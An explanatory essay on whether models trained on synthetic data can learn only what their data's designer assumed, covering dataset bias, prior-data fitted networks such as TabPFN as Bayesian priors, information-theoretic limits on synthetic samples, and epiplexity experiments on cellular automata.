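# Does synthetic training data pass on its designer's assumptions, and can learned models reveal patterns people have not named?

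## What synthetic data is and what the two claims say

Synthetic data consists of training examples produced by a program, a simulator or a trained model rather than recorded from the world. Engineers use it when recordings are scarce, expensive, dangerous to make or private. *AI Insights* (2025), a set of guidance notes from the UK government, gives extreme weather and rare illnesses as cases where real records are too few. Whoever builds the program that generates the data has to decide what goes into it, which raises the question of whether a system trained on the output can learn anything its builder did not already know. A related question is whether a system that learns from recordings without human labels can find patterns that nobody has described.

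Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs examples through the network, measures how far its outputs are from a target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The rule for measuring the error is called the training objective. In supervised learning, people supply the target as a label. For example, they label a photograph "tiger", and the network has to output that word. In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the data itself. The trainer hides or alters part of an example, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph, and the network has to predict what belongs there.

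In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) explain the appeal of self-supervision by comparing how much information labels and images carry. A label for one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, which is about ten bits for a thousand categories. The image carries far more, much of it about how the world is structured. Training a network to predict the image can therefore lead it to learn structure that no label describes.

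### Where training data comes from

Training data has six main origins:

- Natural data without labels. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts to train Meta's image model of that name.
- Natural data with human labels. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into a thousand classes.
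- Procedural data, which comes from an explicit hand-written algorithm. Quanta Magazine (2023) recounts an early example. Dean Pomerleau, working on a self-driving vehicle, could not photograph enough driving conditions and so generated 1,200 road images on a computer.
- Simulated data, which comes from a model of the process behind the recordings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes a project that used the driving simulator CARLA to make images of rare street objects, such as fire hydrants, with the labels attached automatically.
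- Model-written data, the output of another trained model. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) call it increasingly common to train language models on text from the same or similar models.
- Self-play data, which a program makes by playing a game against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, study AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess this way.

Procedural, simulated, model-written and self-play data all count as synthetic. A single training run may use several of these types.

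### Where a designer's assumptions enter

The designer of a generator decides which objects exist, which quantities vary and over what range, and what depends on what. If a street simulator leaves out wheelchairs, a network trained only on its images will have no examples of them. *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) describes this stage as defining the rules, equations and interactions of the process, and uses the term "reality gap" for the problems that arise when these miss something about the world. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) takes an example from the legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, in which a coder who makes synthetic videos of people may set the top human speed based on what he happens to have seen. Choices like these amount to a prior, a set of probabilities over possible worlds that is set before any data from the case at hand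 arrives.

Natural data is also affected, just as much as synthetic data, by three further choices, which are the labels, the training objective and how the data is collected. ImageNet's classes follow WordNet, a database of English word senses, and a network scored on those classes does not score higher for detecting a difference the list omits. Training without labels removes that constraint, but people still choose the objective and how to collect the data. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues for this reason that unlabelled training in vision still involves human supervision.

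The training objective can carry its designer's assumptions. In contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervision, the trainer makes altered copies of one photograph by cropping, recolouring or mirroring it. The network learns to give the copies similar internal representations and other photographs different ones. Whoever picks the alterations therefore decides which differences the network should ignore. Mirroring is harmless for most objects, but Lao points out that it can reverse the meaning of a road sign. The method also assumes that each picture has one main subject, which a microscope image may not have.

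The way a dataset is collected also affects what it contains. Lao shows image-search results in which tigers sit centred in standard poses and cups tend to have their handles on the right. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They trained networks to identify which of three large web collections a photograph came from. The networks reached 84.7% accuracy on new photographs, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they divided a single collection into pretend datasets, and the task soon became intractable, so memorising individual pictures cannot explain the result. They also trained a self-supervised network without source labels, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its features, which still reached 78% accuracy.

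The *DINOv3* training set shows how much selection can go into "unlabelled" data. Siméoni and colleagues used an earlier model to group similar images in the Instagram pool, then sampled evenly across the groups to select 1,689 million images. They added images that resembled chosen seed datasets, and then public collections including ImageNet itself, which alone filled a tenth of the training batches. In short trial runs, accuracy on iNaturalist, a benchmark of species photographs, was 70.1% with the raw pool and 87.0% with the full mixture. On ImageNet, it rose only from 84.8% to 87.2%. Both benchmarks test categories people had already named, so the scores don't show whether curation makes unnamed patterns easier or harder to find.

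Lao accepts that all learning involves human choices and asks only that researchers state theirs. The distinction between labelled and unlabelled data is still more than a matter of wording, because some of the structure in recordings comes from geometry or motion, not human taste. Natural and procedural data also differ, because a camera records whatever is in front of it, including things the photographer never noticed, while a hand-written program outputs only what its code produces.

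### The two claims

Computer vision researchers had an earlier version of this dispute, over features, the properties a system extracts from an image. For years they designed features by hand. The standard ones, SIFT and HOG, summarise small blocks of a picture by the directions of the edges in them. In 2012 a network that learned its own features from the ImageNet collection almost halved the error rate in ImageNet's annual contest. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, then used learned features to find objects within a scene. Their system scored 53.7% on a standard benchmark, against 35.1% for one that searched the same candidate regions with hand-designed features. But Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, observed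 that people understood the learned features much less well than the designed ones. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued more generally that building in human knowledge helps at first and later holds a system back. Researchers still disagree about what counts as building in knowledge. Brown IVL's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) rejects the charge that three-dimensional geometry is a hand-crafted representation, arguing that it is a measurable property of the world.

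A hand-written generator seems to carry its designer's assumptions into the data it produces. The confinement claim builds on this idea and holds that a model trained on synthetic data can learn only what the designer of that data understood. Cofone and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that simulated data relies entirely on background knowledge and assumptions. But they draw a milder conclusion, that such data can be reliable where the rules are well known, as with a board game or gravity. This conclusion concerns accuracy and does not settle whether a model could learn something new from the data.

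The claim depends largely on what "understood" means. Someone who writes down the rules of chess understands every rule but may have no idea what strong play looks like. If everything that follows from the rules counts as understood, the claim is very hard to refute and not very interesting. It can be tested if "understood" covers only what the designer could have stated beforehand.

The phrase "designer's assumptions" fits model-written data even less well, because nobody writes down the regularities that a trained generator contains. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examine organisations that train a generator on private records and share its output instead of the records. They find that, in general, neither the owner of the records nor the recipient knows which properties of the originals the synthetic version reproduces. Such a generator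 could pass on or lose a pattern that its maker never saw.

The discovery claim is that self-supervised learning on natural data can reveal unnamed patterns, meaning predictive regularities that people had not described before a model used them. One solid case is enough to establish this. The confinement claim is a general rule, so it would be false if there were a solid counterexample.

Either claim could be true without the other. Even if confinement is true, discovery could fail because people's choices of pictures and objectives might steer networks back to familiar categories, or because people might already have named everything useful in the field. Confinement could also be false while discovery is true, since a network might learn consequences of a generator's rules that the designer never worked out. Finding a new pattern in telescope images would therefore not be evidence about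 the limits of simulators.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

People call a model superhuman for three different reasons, which support different conclusions. The simplest is that it performs better than people while using concepts they already have. Early chess engines, for example, relied on human chess knowledge and won by examining far more continuations than a person can, which doesn't require any pattern that people haven't named.

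A model may also use a pattern that experts miss unaided but can grasp once shown it. Schut and colleagues describe this as a set difference, M − H, where M is what the machine represents and H is what humans represent. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts in that difference, keeping those that carried information absent from its activity on human games. They then showed four top grandmasters example positions, and all four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions built on the same concepts. The study is small, but it is evidence that humans could learn some of what the machine had learned.

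In the strongest sense, a pattern people have not named is one they cannot detect even after someone tells them what to look for. This is hard to establish, because people may fail to detect a pattern only because nobody has found the right way to show it to them.

The task of identifying which dataset an image came from illustrates the difficulty. In a user study by Liu and He, 20 experts averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the gap to image size. The three datasets contain images of different typical resolutions, and resizing them all to one format leaves faint traces of the original size. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of one dataset, and the networks assigned between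 746 and 831 of them to that dataset. Networks trained on the resizing traces alone scored 88–89%, better than networks trained on the images themselves.

Saleknia and Sabokrou add that the game becomes almost trivial for a person who sees the pictures at their relative sizes. People would then be able to grasp a pattern they could not otherwise detect, but they would be looking at the sizes themselves, while the network works from the traces those sizes leave. It is also unclear whether resolution explains the whole result. When the researchers blurred the traces by resizing each image twice, accuracy fell only to between 68% and 72%, though some traces survived the resizing. The exercise was meant to compare what the pictures show, so the pattern was also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer for reasons unrelated to the question.

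### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test of confinement changes the source of the data and keeps the network, training algorithm, number of examples and computing budget the same. Stanford HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a similar comparison, in which researchers trained one model on 10,000 synthetic user responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same method and budget. They saw clear improvement on the synthetic data and no meaningful improvement on the real data, so a developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have concluded that the training worked.

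The final score should therefore come from natural data. Realistic-looking synthetic images can't replace that test. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that training on pictures from newer text-to-image models gives lower accuracy on real test images than training on pictures from older ones, even though the newer pictures look better. The network's starting parameters also matter, because a network pre-trained on photographs has knowledge that didn't come from the synthetic data. Lao found that vision papers with "unsupervised" in the title have increasingly relied on such pre-trained models since 2020. Finally, before training starts, someone has to record what the designer knows, or hindsight will distort the result.

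To test the discovery claim, researchers compare the model with people, and both should get the same input at the same resolution. If the network was trained on a million examples from each collection, the experts should have had practice and feedback too. Researchers have to search the older literature to establish that nobody had already described the pattern. The pattern should also remain predictive in data that other people collected with other equipment, because an artifact of how one collection was processed would not.

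## Theory: a simulator acts as a prior

For one family of networks, there is a short proof that a generator's design amounts to a prior. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced these prior-data fitted networks, which learn from synthetic datasets how to make predictions on real ones. The best known, TabPFN, predicts missing entries in one column of a table, such as whether each patient in a set of hospital records will return within a month.

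### How a prior-data fitted network learns

An ordinary network trains on many examples from one dataset. A prior-data fitted network trains on many whole datasets, each from a different made-up process. Training repeats this loop:

1. Draw a process from the generator. A process is a rule that links inputs to answers, such as a curve or a small random program.
2. Use the process to make a dataset of inputs and answers.
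3. Hide some of the answers.
4. Give the network everything else, and have it output a probability for each possible value of the hidden answers.
5. Penalise the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, adjust its parameters slightly, and start again with a new process.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. A user gives the network a real dataset with known answers, plus a new input, and the network predicts the answer for that input in a single pass. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind language models, because transformers can take a whole dataset as input.

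### Why the best possible network is Bayesian

Call the visible dataset D, the new input x and its hidden answer y. The network outputs a probability q(y | x, D). The loss L is the average penalty over everything the generator produces:

L = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ]

To find the q that makes L smallest, hold x and D fixed and average over y first. Among all the generated datasets that contain this x and this D, the hidden answer is y with some probability p(y | x, D). The average penalty for this x and D is therefore

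−Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. H(p), the entropy of p, measures how unpredictable the answer is, and no network can change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when q and p are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs exactly p(y | x, D) for every x and D that the generator can produce.

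This p is what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution. Write t for a process and p(t) for how often the generator draws it. Suppose for now that the new input x carries no information about the process by itself. Then

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) p(t | D), where p(t | D) is proportional to p(D | t) p(t)

and the sum runs over processes. A perfect network weights each process by how often the generator draws it, multiplied by how well it explains the visible data, and then averages the predictions of all the processes. So there is an exact sense in which the network transmits its designer's assumptions. Its answers are those of Bayes' rule with the generator's frequencies as the prior. A designer can go wrong by leaving a process out or by giving it the wrong frequency.

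Trained networks come close to this ideal where researchers can check. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes, a standard family of random curves for which the exact answer has a formula. The predicted averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. *Universal priors* (2026) likewise found a pretrained transformer very close to the exact Bayesian estimator under its training prior. However, the guarantee covers only data that the generator can produce. Even within that data, a network can make large errors on very rare datasets, because the loss is an average and these errors add almost nothing to it.

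### A coin the generator cannot make

Suppose a generator makes two kinds of coin equally often, one with a heads probability of 0.3 and one with 0.5. After seeing 100 flips of one coin, a perfect network will predict a chance of heads on the next flip close to 0.3 if there were fewer than 35 heads, and close to 0.5 if there were more than 45. Now suppose the network sees 100 flips of a real coin whose heads probability is 0.8, and 80 of them are heads.

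The log-probability of those flips under a coin with heads probability h is 80 ln(h) + 20 ln(1 − h), measured in nats. A lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Heads probability | Log-probability of the 100 flips |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −103.5 |
| 0.5 | −69.3 |
| 0.8 | −50.0 |

The evidence favours 0.5 over 0.3 by about 34 nats, or odds of roughly 670 trillion to one. The network therefore assigns almost all its probability to the coin being fair. It gives a 96% probability to between 40 and 60 heads in the next 100 flips, but the real coin will produce about 80. More flips strengthen the wrong conclusion. A fair coin gives 80 or more heads in 100 flips less than once in a billion attempts, but Bayes' rule compares only the processes on the list, so it does not show when all of them fit badly.

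A simulator is misspecified when the true process is not among those it can produce. As data accumulate, the posterior typically settles on whichever available process has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if that divergence is large.

Now suppose the generator makes the 0.8 coin 1% of the time and splits the other 99% evenly. After 100 flips, the data favour 0.8 over 0.5 by about 19 nats. The low prior weight reduces that lead by only 3.9 nats, which about 20 flips would offset, so the odds for 0.8 are about 4.7 million to one. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, 0.8 would lead by about 470 to one. More data can overcome a low prior weight, but not a weight of zero. This is a reason to make generators broad even if that makes them less realistic, as domain randomization does for images.

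Poor weights can still matter when data are scarce. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) describes the strength of a prior as a number of imaginary observations, an idea it traces to the statistician I. J. Good. A prior for a coin's chance of heads might cover every possible value but centre on 0.4. If it has the strength of 10 imaginary flips, 80 heads in 100 real flips give an estimate of 0.76. If it has the strength of 1,000, the same flips give 0.44, and reaching 0.76 takes about 9,000 real flips with the same share of heads.

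A real network may also behave less predictably than the perfect one. The two-coin generator almost never produces 80 heads in 100 flips, so training barely constrains the network's output in that case, which might be 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires, or something else. Cosmologists have encountered overconfident networks of this kind.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A generator can contain an assumption its designer never intended. Researchers have used prior-data fitted networks to estimate a treatment's average effect from records where nobody assigned the treatment at random. The main difficulty is confounding. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, simply comparing treated and untreated patients makes the drug look worse than it is.

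In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) measured how much confounding appears in the training data of such networks. For each of three networks, including TabPFN, they drew 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the training prior. They then computed the gap in each dataset between the true average effect and the plain difference between treated and untreated groups. The gaps clustered tightly around zero. They attribute this to the prior drawing the rules for treatment and outcomes at random, so that the two rarely depend on the same patient characteristics.

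They call the result prior-induced confounding bias. These generators give strong confounding a low weight, so a network trained on them starts out with nearly all its probability on the plain comparison being right, and its estimates lean in that direction. In the coin example, which has only three possible processes, data soon correct a low starting weight. In the much larger space of possible treatment and outcome rules, the bias can shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error, or not at all. The network's stated uncertainty can then be misleading even on a large dataset.

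Melnychuk and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. For each patient, they subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one and divide the difference by the estimated probability of the treatment that the patient received. They reverse the sign for untreated patients, average the results over all patients, and add that average to the estimated effect. If the network has underestimated confounding, its prediction errors will lean in one direction, and the correction shifts the estimate to compensate. This step needs a second model to predict who gets treated.

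The correction was tested on 77 datasets from a 2016 competition, in which the true effects are known. Among the variants built on TabPFN, the corrected ones agreed best with a standard statistical estimator in 71% of runs. They also had the best-calibrated uncertainty on 57% of the datasets. The correction changed little for CausalPFN, a network whose training data included what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. The correction also has limits on larger datasets, because TabPFN estimates treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 poorly.

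The formula above also assumes, without saying so, that a new input x carries no information about the process. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that this is false for common generators, in which one random mechanism produces both the inputs and the labels. Suppose the data form two clusters, blue and red, and the network has seen many blue points but only a few red ones. The blue cluster's position is then well established, but the red cluster could be almost anywhere, so a new point far from both is more likely to be red. A network trained on such data learns this inference. When Kobialka and colleagues trained a network on a generator small enough for exact calculation, its outputs matched the formula that uses x as evidence about the process.

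The inference is sound if the generator is right about how inputs and labels relate. If the generator is misspecified, the inference can do harm, because the posterior settles on the process that best explains inputs and labels together. That process may describe the inputs well but predict the labels badly, and Kobialka and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in label prediction has no upper limit. The assumed relation between inputs and labels can also help. Kobialka and colleagues trained a network to use extra unlabelled rows as evidence, and it was more accurate than a matched network without them.

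In both cases the network learns the assumptions built into the generator's code, which can differ from what its designer believes. For example, a network can learn to treat confounding as weak even if nobody believes that it is.

### Why synthetic samples add no evidence

Some analysts enlarge a small dataset by fitting a generator to it and adding the generator's output. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* that this adds no information about the quantity of interest. Call that quantity θ, the real sample X and the synthetic sample S. The generator depends only on X, so the probability of S given X does not depend on θ. The log-probability of X and S together is therefore the log-probability of X plus a term that does not contain θ.

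Fisher information, the usual measure of how sharply data pin down an unknown quantity, depends on how the log-probability changes as θ changes. The extra term never changes with θ, so

I(X, S) = I(X)

Someone who receives only the synthetic sample has at most I(X), and often less. The result is a relative of the data processing inequality.

An estimate from 100 flips of the 0.8 coin has a standard error of about 0.04. If an analyst fits a simulated coin to those flips, generates a million more from it and mistakenly analyses them all as real, the apparent standard error falls to 0.0004, but the estimate is still about as far from the truth as it was after the original 100 flips.

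The theorem covers generators built from the sample alone. Dale and colleagues accept that synthetic data can bring in outside knowledge, such as the laws of physics or the fact that a rotated photograph still shows the same objects. They argue that such data act as a prior, which the analyst has to justify. Misra (2025), in *Foundation Priors*, makes a similar argument about text from language models. Someone who asks a model for ice-cream sales in Chicago expects higher sales in summer than in winter, and will probably reword the request until the answer fits that pattern. The output then reflects the user's expectations as well as the model's training. Misra proposes a "trust" parameter to make explicit how much weight the synthetic answers get.

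Prior-data fitted networks avoid this double counting. They learn how to weigh evidence by training on synthetic datasets, and the evidence comes from the real rows the user supplies.

### TabPFN on real tables

If a network gets all its assumptions from its generator, a poor generator should produce a network that fails on real data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained TabPFN on about 100 million synthetic tables and tested it on real ones. Nothing in the generator is specific to medicine, finance or any other subject. For each table, it draws a random diagram of causes and effects, feeds random noise in at the top, and passes the numbers along the arrows, transforming them with small neural networks, decision trees or rounding into categories. It then picks some points in the diagram as columns and another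 as the answer to predict.

The main test used 29 classification and 28 regression datasets of real data, each with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Hollmann and colleagues split each dataset ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. They compared TabPFN with established methods, including CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so the best method got 1 and the worst got 0.

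| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

In classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rivals tuned for four hours. The rescaling makes small differences look large when all methods do about equally well, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. But the result strongly suggests that synthetic training can be useful without knowledge of the subject. The designers knew nothing about the contents of most of the test tables. They supplied a broad prior over how columns can depend on one another, and the model used the real rows to infer which dependencies were likely in each table.

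The approach has since spread. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists TabFM and TabICL among the models that train only on synthetic tables. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors*, applied the approach to networks of linked items, such as airports or research papers. Their generator has an explicit setting for the tendency of linked items to share a label, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The trained model averaged 71.27% accuracy on 23 real benchmarks. On a network of Brazilian airports, it scored 75%, against 58% for the better of two standard graph networks trained on that airport data. On a network of Amazon computer products, it scored 81%, against 87% for the better standard graph network.

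TabPFN's developers changed its generator after finding a gap in it. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, notes that an earlier version handled ordinary waves well but struggled with rapid oscillations. The developers improved the wave-like functions in the generator, and the new version handled both. They also added tables with spatial structure, tables that change over time, and tasks in which the test rows differ from the training rows.

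They tested TabPFN-3 on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. It beat tuned combinations of the leading tree-based methods in at least 80% of comparisons. Developers of rival models use the same benchmark, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) places TabPFN-3 slightly below its own model.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that models of this kind had fallen behind tuned conventional ones when the test rows came from a later period or from a new group, such as a hospital absent from the training rows. The developers changed the generator to produce more tables in which the test rows come from a new group. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, the new version matched the best conventional methods on both kinds of test. When larger datasets are included, tuned conventional neural networks still lead on both. The new version also had about four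 times as many parameters and a new way of encoding table entries, so the improvement cannot be credited to the generator alone.

These repairs fit the coin example, since adding missing processes improved the results. Although the network trained only on synthetic tables, real data influenced the generator indirectly, because the developers learned from real tables what the synthetic ones lacked. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports a case where the advantage over older methods does not hold.

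### What further training on real tables adds

In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) continued training the 2025 version of TabPFN on 71 real tables from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. To keep test tables out of the training data, they used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, since every test table was smaller, and checked names, columns and rows for overlap. They also penalised large changes to the parameters so that the network would keep what it had learned from synthetic tables.

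On the same 29 classification datasets, the average rescaled score rose from 0.954 to 0.976. The choice of real tables mattered a great deal, since training on about 97,000 small tables from a web crawl, averaging roughly 100 rows each, made the network worse. The gain also increased as the training tables grew from 2,048 to 20,000 rows, so part of it may come from the tables' length rather than from their being real.

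A better generator can apparently make up for a lack of real tables. On the TabArena benchmark, TabPFN-3, which trained only on synthetic tables, finished 72 rating points above a tuned combination of previous-generation models that had also trained on real tables. That lead corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. TabPFN-3 also had a new architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

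## Theory: learning more than the generator's author put in

Adding a fitted generator's output to a real sample gives an analyst no new evidence. This is a special case of the data processing inequality, which covers any processing of any data. A synthetic dataset is the output of a program that somebody wrote, so the inequality seems to prove the confinement claim.

### The argument that processing adds no information

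The inequality concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let X be something unknown about the world, D the data a learner receives, and Z whatever the learner computes from D. If Z depends on X only through D, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives a short proof that Z carries no more information about X than D does. The information that D and Z together carry about X equals both I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) and I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z). Z adds no information about X once D is known, so I(X; Z | D) is zero. Therefore I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z), and the subtracted term is never negative.

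Li and colleagues apply this to models that train on their own output. Each version depends on the world only through the version before it, so its information about the task cannot increase. In one of their projects, a model had to infer a user's requirements and judge whether answers met them. They repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts, and each time it accepted fewer of the same answers, until it rejected nearly all of them. An outside signal S, such as a program that tests the answers, raises the limit to I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

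A second version of the argument does not need probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Anyone with a program for x and a program for a transformation f can run one after the other to print f(x). Therefore

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a small constant. If a simulator draws its random numbers from a short seed, it can fill any number of hard disks, and the Kolmogorov complexity of their contents will barely exceed the size of its code.

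AlphaZero learned chess from rules that fit in a few hundred bytes and stored what it learned in tens of millions of parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the person who wrote the code already has everything that is in the data.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that both results assume an observer with unlimited computation. For such an observer, having the rules amounts to having all their consequences. Any other observer has to work out the consequences, and may not have enough computation to do so.

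The paper's simplest example is a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. Only the seed is uncertain, so the string's Shannon entropy is k bits. But if the generator is good enough for cryptography, no practical algorithm can distinguish its output from n fair coin flips. The output therefore has almost n bits of unpredictability for anyone with realistic computing power, even though a deterministic program produced it from k random bits.

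Unpredictability gives a learner nothing to learn, so Finzi and colleagues separate it from structure. They consider only programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time limit T. Among these, the best program P* gives the shortest total description:

P* minimises |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's predictions. The two parts of the minimum define two quantities:

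- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[ log₂ 1/P*(X) ]

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that an observer with time T can extract. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

Recording a million flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 takes about 722,000 bits with the best model. That model is little more than the number 0.8, so the flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that repeats 01 has little of either. Data have high epiplexity only if their best description within the compute limit includes a long program.

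Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate the two quantities from the training curves. In the simpler method, they record the network's loss on each new example z_i just before it trains on that example. They then subtract the finished network's loss on the same example and add up the differences:

S ≈ Σ ( log₂ 1/P_i(z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(z_i) )

P_i is the network at step i, and P_M is the final network. The sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss per token (one unit of the sequence a model reads) falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.5 bits over a million tokens, the area is 250,000 bits. The area is small for random data, because the curve stays flat, and for trivial data, because the loss drops at once.

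This method is a rule of thumb. A more rigorous method trains a student network on examples drawn from a teacher network and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two at every step. The total is close to the number of bits needed to reconstruct the student. The rigorous method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. With either method, the researchers try many network sizes and training lengths and keep the combination with the shortest total description for a given amount of computation. That network's loss on fresh data gives the time-bounded entropy.

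### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update together. Whether a cell is on after an update depends on three cells, namely the cell itself and the ones immediately to its left and right. There are 256 possible rules, each with a standard number.

The researchers trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated both quantities for a test set of 100 million tokens. The first row determines the last, so by Shannon's measure none of the rules leaves any uncertainty.

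| Rule | How a cell updates | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Becomes the opposite of its left neighbour | Drops quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Takes its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Makes no progress | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Reverses if either neighbour is on, otherwise stays the same | Falls slowly as computation increases | Medium | High |

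Under rule 15, an even number of steps moves the original pattern sideways, so the network only has to learn to copy. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the network learns nothing. Rule 54 mixes apparent randomness with regular patterns, and the network keeps finding more of the patterns. All three programs are about equally short, and their author could explain each in a sentence. The length of a generator's code therefore does not determine how much a network can learn from its output.

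The formal definition does not quite support these measurements, however. It allows any program that runs within the time limit, and an ordinary program can apply any of these rules 48 times to a 64-cell row with only 3,072 cell updates. If such programs count, all three rules have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy on this task. The measured differences reflect what transformers learn with the usual training. Finzi and colleagues list their reliance on one architecture and one training method as a source of error, but expect it to matter little in most cases. It matters a great deal here, though less for the confinement claim, which is about trained networks. In a separate experiment with 32 cells and only four steps, a network did learn to predict rule 30.

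### An inference method that the generator does not contain

A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work backward from the clues. Finzi and colleagues took this comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and built a small version of it with Markov chains.

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. For eight symbols, those probabilities form a table with eight rows, one for each current symbol. The generating program fills a table at random, uses it to write a sequence of 512 symbols, and deletes some of the rows. The network receives the remaining rows followed by the sequence, and predicts each symbol in turn.

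The network can look up the probabilities when the current symbol's row is visible, but it has to estimate them from the sequence so far when the row is missing. For example, if A followed 12 of the first 20 Bs, the chance of A after B is probably near 60%. When the program deleted some rows but not all, the network's final loss matched the theoretical value for using both methods. It learned to look up probabilities before it learned to estimate them. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than when all the rows were visible or all were missing.

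The generating program always has the full table, so it contains no code for estimating a missing row. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that a model can at best copy the procedure that made its data. It does not refute the claim that a model is confined to what a designer could have stated beforehand, since any statistician would have suggested estimating the row by counting. Prior-data fitted networks learn to infer a hidden process in the same way, because their training objective rewards it.

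In a harder version, the network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Its loss settled at the theoretical minimum of one bit per hidden cell. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the network tried every way of filling them in (32 ways for five cells). Epiplexity also rose as more cells were hidden.

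### Shortcuts for long calculations

In Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid, each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Larger patterns appear anyway, including "gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid. Someone without the computing power to simulate every step can still predict much of what happens by spotting the gliders and knowing how fast they move and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes more words to write down than the rules do, but using it takes less calculation.

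Finzi and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained networks, again using rule 54 but with 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others also wrote out every fourth row along the way, so each prediction covered only four steps. With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity of the shortest description dropped sharply.

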